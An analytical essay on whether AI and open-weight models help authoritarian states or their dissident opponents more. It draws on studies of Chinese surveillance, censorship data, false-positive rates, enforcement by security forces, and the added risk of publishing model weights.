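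Recorded protests in China have kept rising as surveillance has grown, as Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, an analysis from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). This seems to conflict with the result from Beraja and colleagues, but both can be true, because unpaid wages and seized land can bring out more protesters each year even if the cameras keep others at home. The PRIO figures show that surveillance has not ended protest, and Beraja and colleagues estimate how much more protest there might have been without it.

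Government spending on repression also led to better products. In the two years after a firm won its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Many were for commercial customers. Such firms were also about three times as likely to start exporting, so one government's purchases made better tools available to others.

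### One free model, two users

Chu, Chang and Lin (2025), in *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, extend the argument to whole countries. They find that advances in AI and communication technology over about ten years held back democracy in many places. They argue that the technology complements the tax files, health records and identity registers that rulers have and civic groups can't see. Their mathematical proof assumes this complementarity and shows that rulers gain more as a result, so it can't be evidence that the complementarity exists. Treating AI and older technology together also makes it hard to tell how much AI contributed.

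The same free model could help both sides. Suppose a group of ten people has collected 4,000 statements and court papers from prisoners' families, but its members have other work and can read only 400 a month. A ministry has six million intercepted messages and files, and its 2,500 clerks read a million a month. Both then download the same model, which can read each collection within a month.

| Invented figures | Ten-person group | Ministry |
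|---|---|---|
| Documents it holds | 4,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Read in a month without the model | 400 | 1,000,000 |
| Read in a month with the model | 4,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Increase in proportion | 10 times | 6 times |
| Extra documents read | 3,600 | 5,000,000 |

The group becomes ten times as productive, a larger proportional gain than the ministry's, but the ministry gains far more in total. Gladstein's argument that agents help small groups most relies on the proportions, and he may well be right about them. But the total matters when one side is hunting the other. Suppose one of the ministry's six million files contains a careless message that gives away a member of the group. Before the ministry had the model, its clerks had a one in six chance of reading it that month. Now the model will read it, which puts the group's members in more danger, although the model might miss what the message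 reveals.

The total can also overstate the ministry's advantage. Most of its extra five million files contain little of interest, whereas a single court paper that proves torture could embarrass the government around the world. Some of the group's work, such as publicity or a legal appeal, doesn't depend on how many files the ministry reads. The model will probably help the group more with this kind of work and the ministry more with finding people.

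Opponents can sometimes get the state's records. The Russian group that found stuffed ballot boxes was searching the government's own camera footage. In April 2024 the Cyber Partisans, a Belarusian hacker group, said they had copied the personnel files of more than 8,600 employees of the country's security service, still called the KGB. They set up a chatbot meant to recognise KGB officers from photographs. A leak, or a law that forces officials to publish their records, may therefore help a dissident group more than a slightly better model would.

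### Ten dissidents in a million people

A government that has read everything still has to decide whom to suspect. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that this will always be a problem because dissidents are rare. If a system that judges 99 per cent of people correctly scans a million citizens, ten of whom are real threats to the government, it will probably find all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags will be a real threat.

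Police who pursue everybody on the list waste time and make enemies of people who had done nothing, but if they require stronger grounds for suspicion, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian think no future model can remove this trade-off, because people keep changing how they speak and behave to avoid detection, and local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors.

The choice may be permanent, but better software can make it much easier. If the ministry ran its 10,000 suspects through a second check that was also 99 per cent accurate and made unrelated mistakes, only about 100 innocent people would remain under suspicion. Real checks often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. But careful second readings used to require skilled staff, and language models can now do them cheaply. Some governments also care little about whether they arrest innocent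 people.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the police already have a name or a face. After Nikolay Glukhin demonstrated alone in 2019, the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his privacy, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court. Beraja and colleagues also studied facial recognition, which helps police most once someone has turned up at a protest. False alarms cause the most difficulty when a government tries to predict who will become an opponent.

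People may also behave as though the system were better than it is. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Visible failures weaken the bluff. When people who had lost access to their savings tried to travel to a protest in 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly stopped them by turning their health codes red in China's Covid app. A red code was supposed to mean a risk of infection, so the incident made it obvious that officials could misuse the system.

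### Censors with too little to read

Roberts told Truex that censorship leaves the censor's own software with too few examples to learn from, and Eddie Yang measured this limit. Using data on censorship in China, he found that censorship software became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased, according to results quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). The loss of accuracy was larger in a crisis, and more data did not easily fix the problem.

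Nathan Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, is encouraged that Chinese internet users keep inventing puns and coded phrases. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), he notes that companies therefore still use people to judge doubtful cases. He advises Chinese people who post on Western sites to write plainly, so that censors can't learn new codes from their posts.

But the limit applies more to speech than to behaviour. Karpa and colleagues argue that surveillance gives authoritarian states more data for AI than democracies can easily collect. People can avoid criticising the government, but most can't avoid walking past cameras, making payments or carrying a phone. This probably explains why Yang found that repression weakens censorship software, while Beraja and colleagues found that facial recognition works.

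Open models may also weaken Yang's limit. He found that text from freer countries can improve the censor's software, although Law cites research suggesting that it doesn't fully make up for the missing examples. A language model published by an American company has been trained on a vast amount of uncensored text, including Chinese writing from abroad. A censor who downloads it gets some of the benefit of that text without collecting it. The censor could also describe a new kind of forbidden post in a sentence and use the model to find such posts, instead of gathering thousands of examples.

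The model would still miss a joke that first appeared that morning, and it might not recognize slang used on only one Chinese website. In November 2022, protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. Censors could add pictures of blank paper to their list within hours, but a crowd may gather in that time. Repeating Yang's experiment with the latest open-weight models would show how much of the limit remains, but nobody seems to have done so.

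### Who carries out the orders?

A state that has a list of suspects still needs people to arrest them. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (*Journal of Democracy*, October 2026), Lian argues that autocrats still rely on people to use force for them, and that those people can shirk, disobey or change sides. Serbian police did so in 2000.

In Iran, surveillance cameras failed to make women cover their hair, and they didn't stop millions of people from joining protests across all 31 provinces in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived through extreme violence, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Enough armed men, including foreign militias, obeyed orders to carry out the violence. Iran supports Lian's view that rulers still depend on people to use force, but it also shows that those people may obey.

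AI could make rulers less dependent on the people who carry out their orders. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, in the same issue of the *Journal of Democracy*, warns that autocrats will use AI to find officials who leak documents or quietly refuse to cooperate. Truex quotes a more extreme worry, that AI could carry out orders too cruel for humans to accept. Beraja and colleagues found a small step towards needing fewer people. About a year after buying AI, Chinese police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

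There is little sign so far that repression has become cheap. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent about 1.33 trillion yuan on domestic security in 2019, compared with an official military budget of 1.19 trillion. According to leaked documents he describes, the surveillance systems China sells abroad still rely on human analysts to review the software's alerts. For the next few years, AI will probably do more to change how governments choose whom to arrest than to replace the people who make the arrests.

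### What does publishing the weights add?

Almost all of this evidence is about technology that governments built or bought. The Chinese police bought their facial recognition from companies under contract, and would have had it even if nobody had published a model. Open weights should be judged, as with marginal risk, by how much publication adds to what each side could do anyway.

| User | What it could use without open weights | What publication adds |
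|---|---|---|
| A state whose companies build leading models | Those companies' models | Little |
| A state that can afford to buy | Foreign systems, as long as the seller cooperates | A lower price, and no seller who can withdraw |
| A poorer state with few staff | Cheap surveillance packages, or a closed model whose maker may close the account | Possibly a lot, if it has messages and records to search |
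| A dissident group | A closed model that may not serve its country, and whose maker can read its questions | Privacy, and a copy that nobody can withdraw |

In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts whose users, apparently in China, were asking ChatGPT for help with software to monitor social media for calls to protest. The software seemed to run on one of Meta's open-weight Llama models. According to its sales material, Chinese security services received the results, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this. An open American model may have helped Chinese surveillance, but the software's makers could easily have switched to a Chinese model. Meta's decision to publish Llama probably saved them some work but gave them little that they couldn't have had anyway.

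OpenAI could close those accounts, but Meta had no way to take back its model. This is a serious argument against openness, even for someone who cares only about dissidents. A company that runs a closed model could in principle serve the human rights group and refuse the ministry, but it would have to recognise the ministry behind a false name and be willing to turn down the business. Some American companies don't offer their models in China or Iran, which shuts out the dissident along with her government, though the government can more easily look for another supplier.

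Carrozza and colleagues think AI may do the most damage in countries that are only now becoming more authoritarian. China took decades to build its system of cameras, police stations and neighbourhood committees, but poorer governments can now buy important parts of it ready-made. Myanmar's military government has an obvious interest in such systems, and elected governments in Indonesia, the Philippines and Sri Lanka also want some of them.

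Those packages are company products, so they aren't evidence about open weights. But a published model could remove another obstacle, the cost of reading what a government collects. Suppose a ministry intercepts a million messages a day, each about 200 tokens long. A small open model that costs 20 cents per million tokens to run could read them all for about $40 a day. Without it, the ministry would need 50,000 clerks, at the earlier example's rate of 20 messages per clerk per day. A closed model might be nearly as cheap, but its maker would see the million private messages coming in each day and could refuse to process them.

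Such a government may gain little from a free model because it keeps its records on paper, has few cameras and lacks the engineers to connect a model to its telephone network. A free model is of little use to a police force that can't intercept messages. However, companies sell interception equipment, and a government that already owns some but can't afford clerks to read the messages would gain a great deal.

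The government's opponents would gain as well, because they also have few staff and little money. Whether they would gain more than the government probably depends on what they need the model for. A group that works openly, by filing court cases and publishing reports, could become much more effective, and the police already know who its members are. A group that survives because nobody has had time to read its members' messages would be in greater danger, even if it used the model every day.
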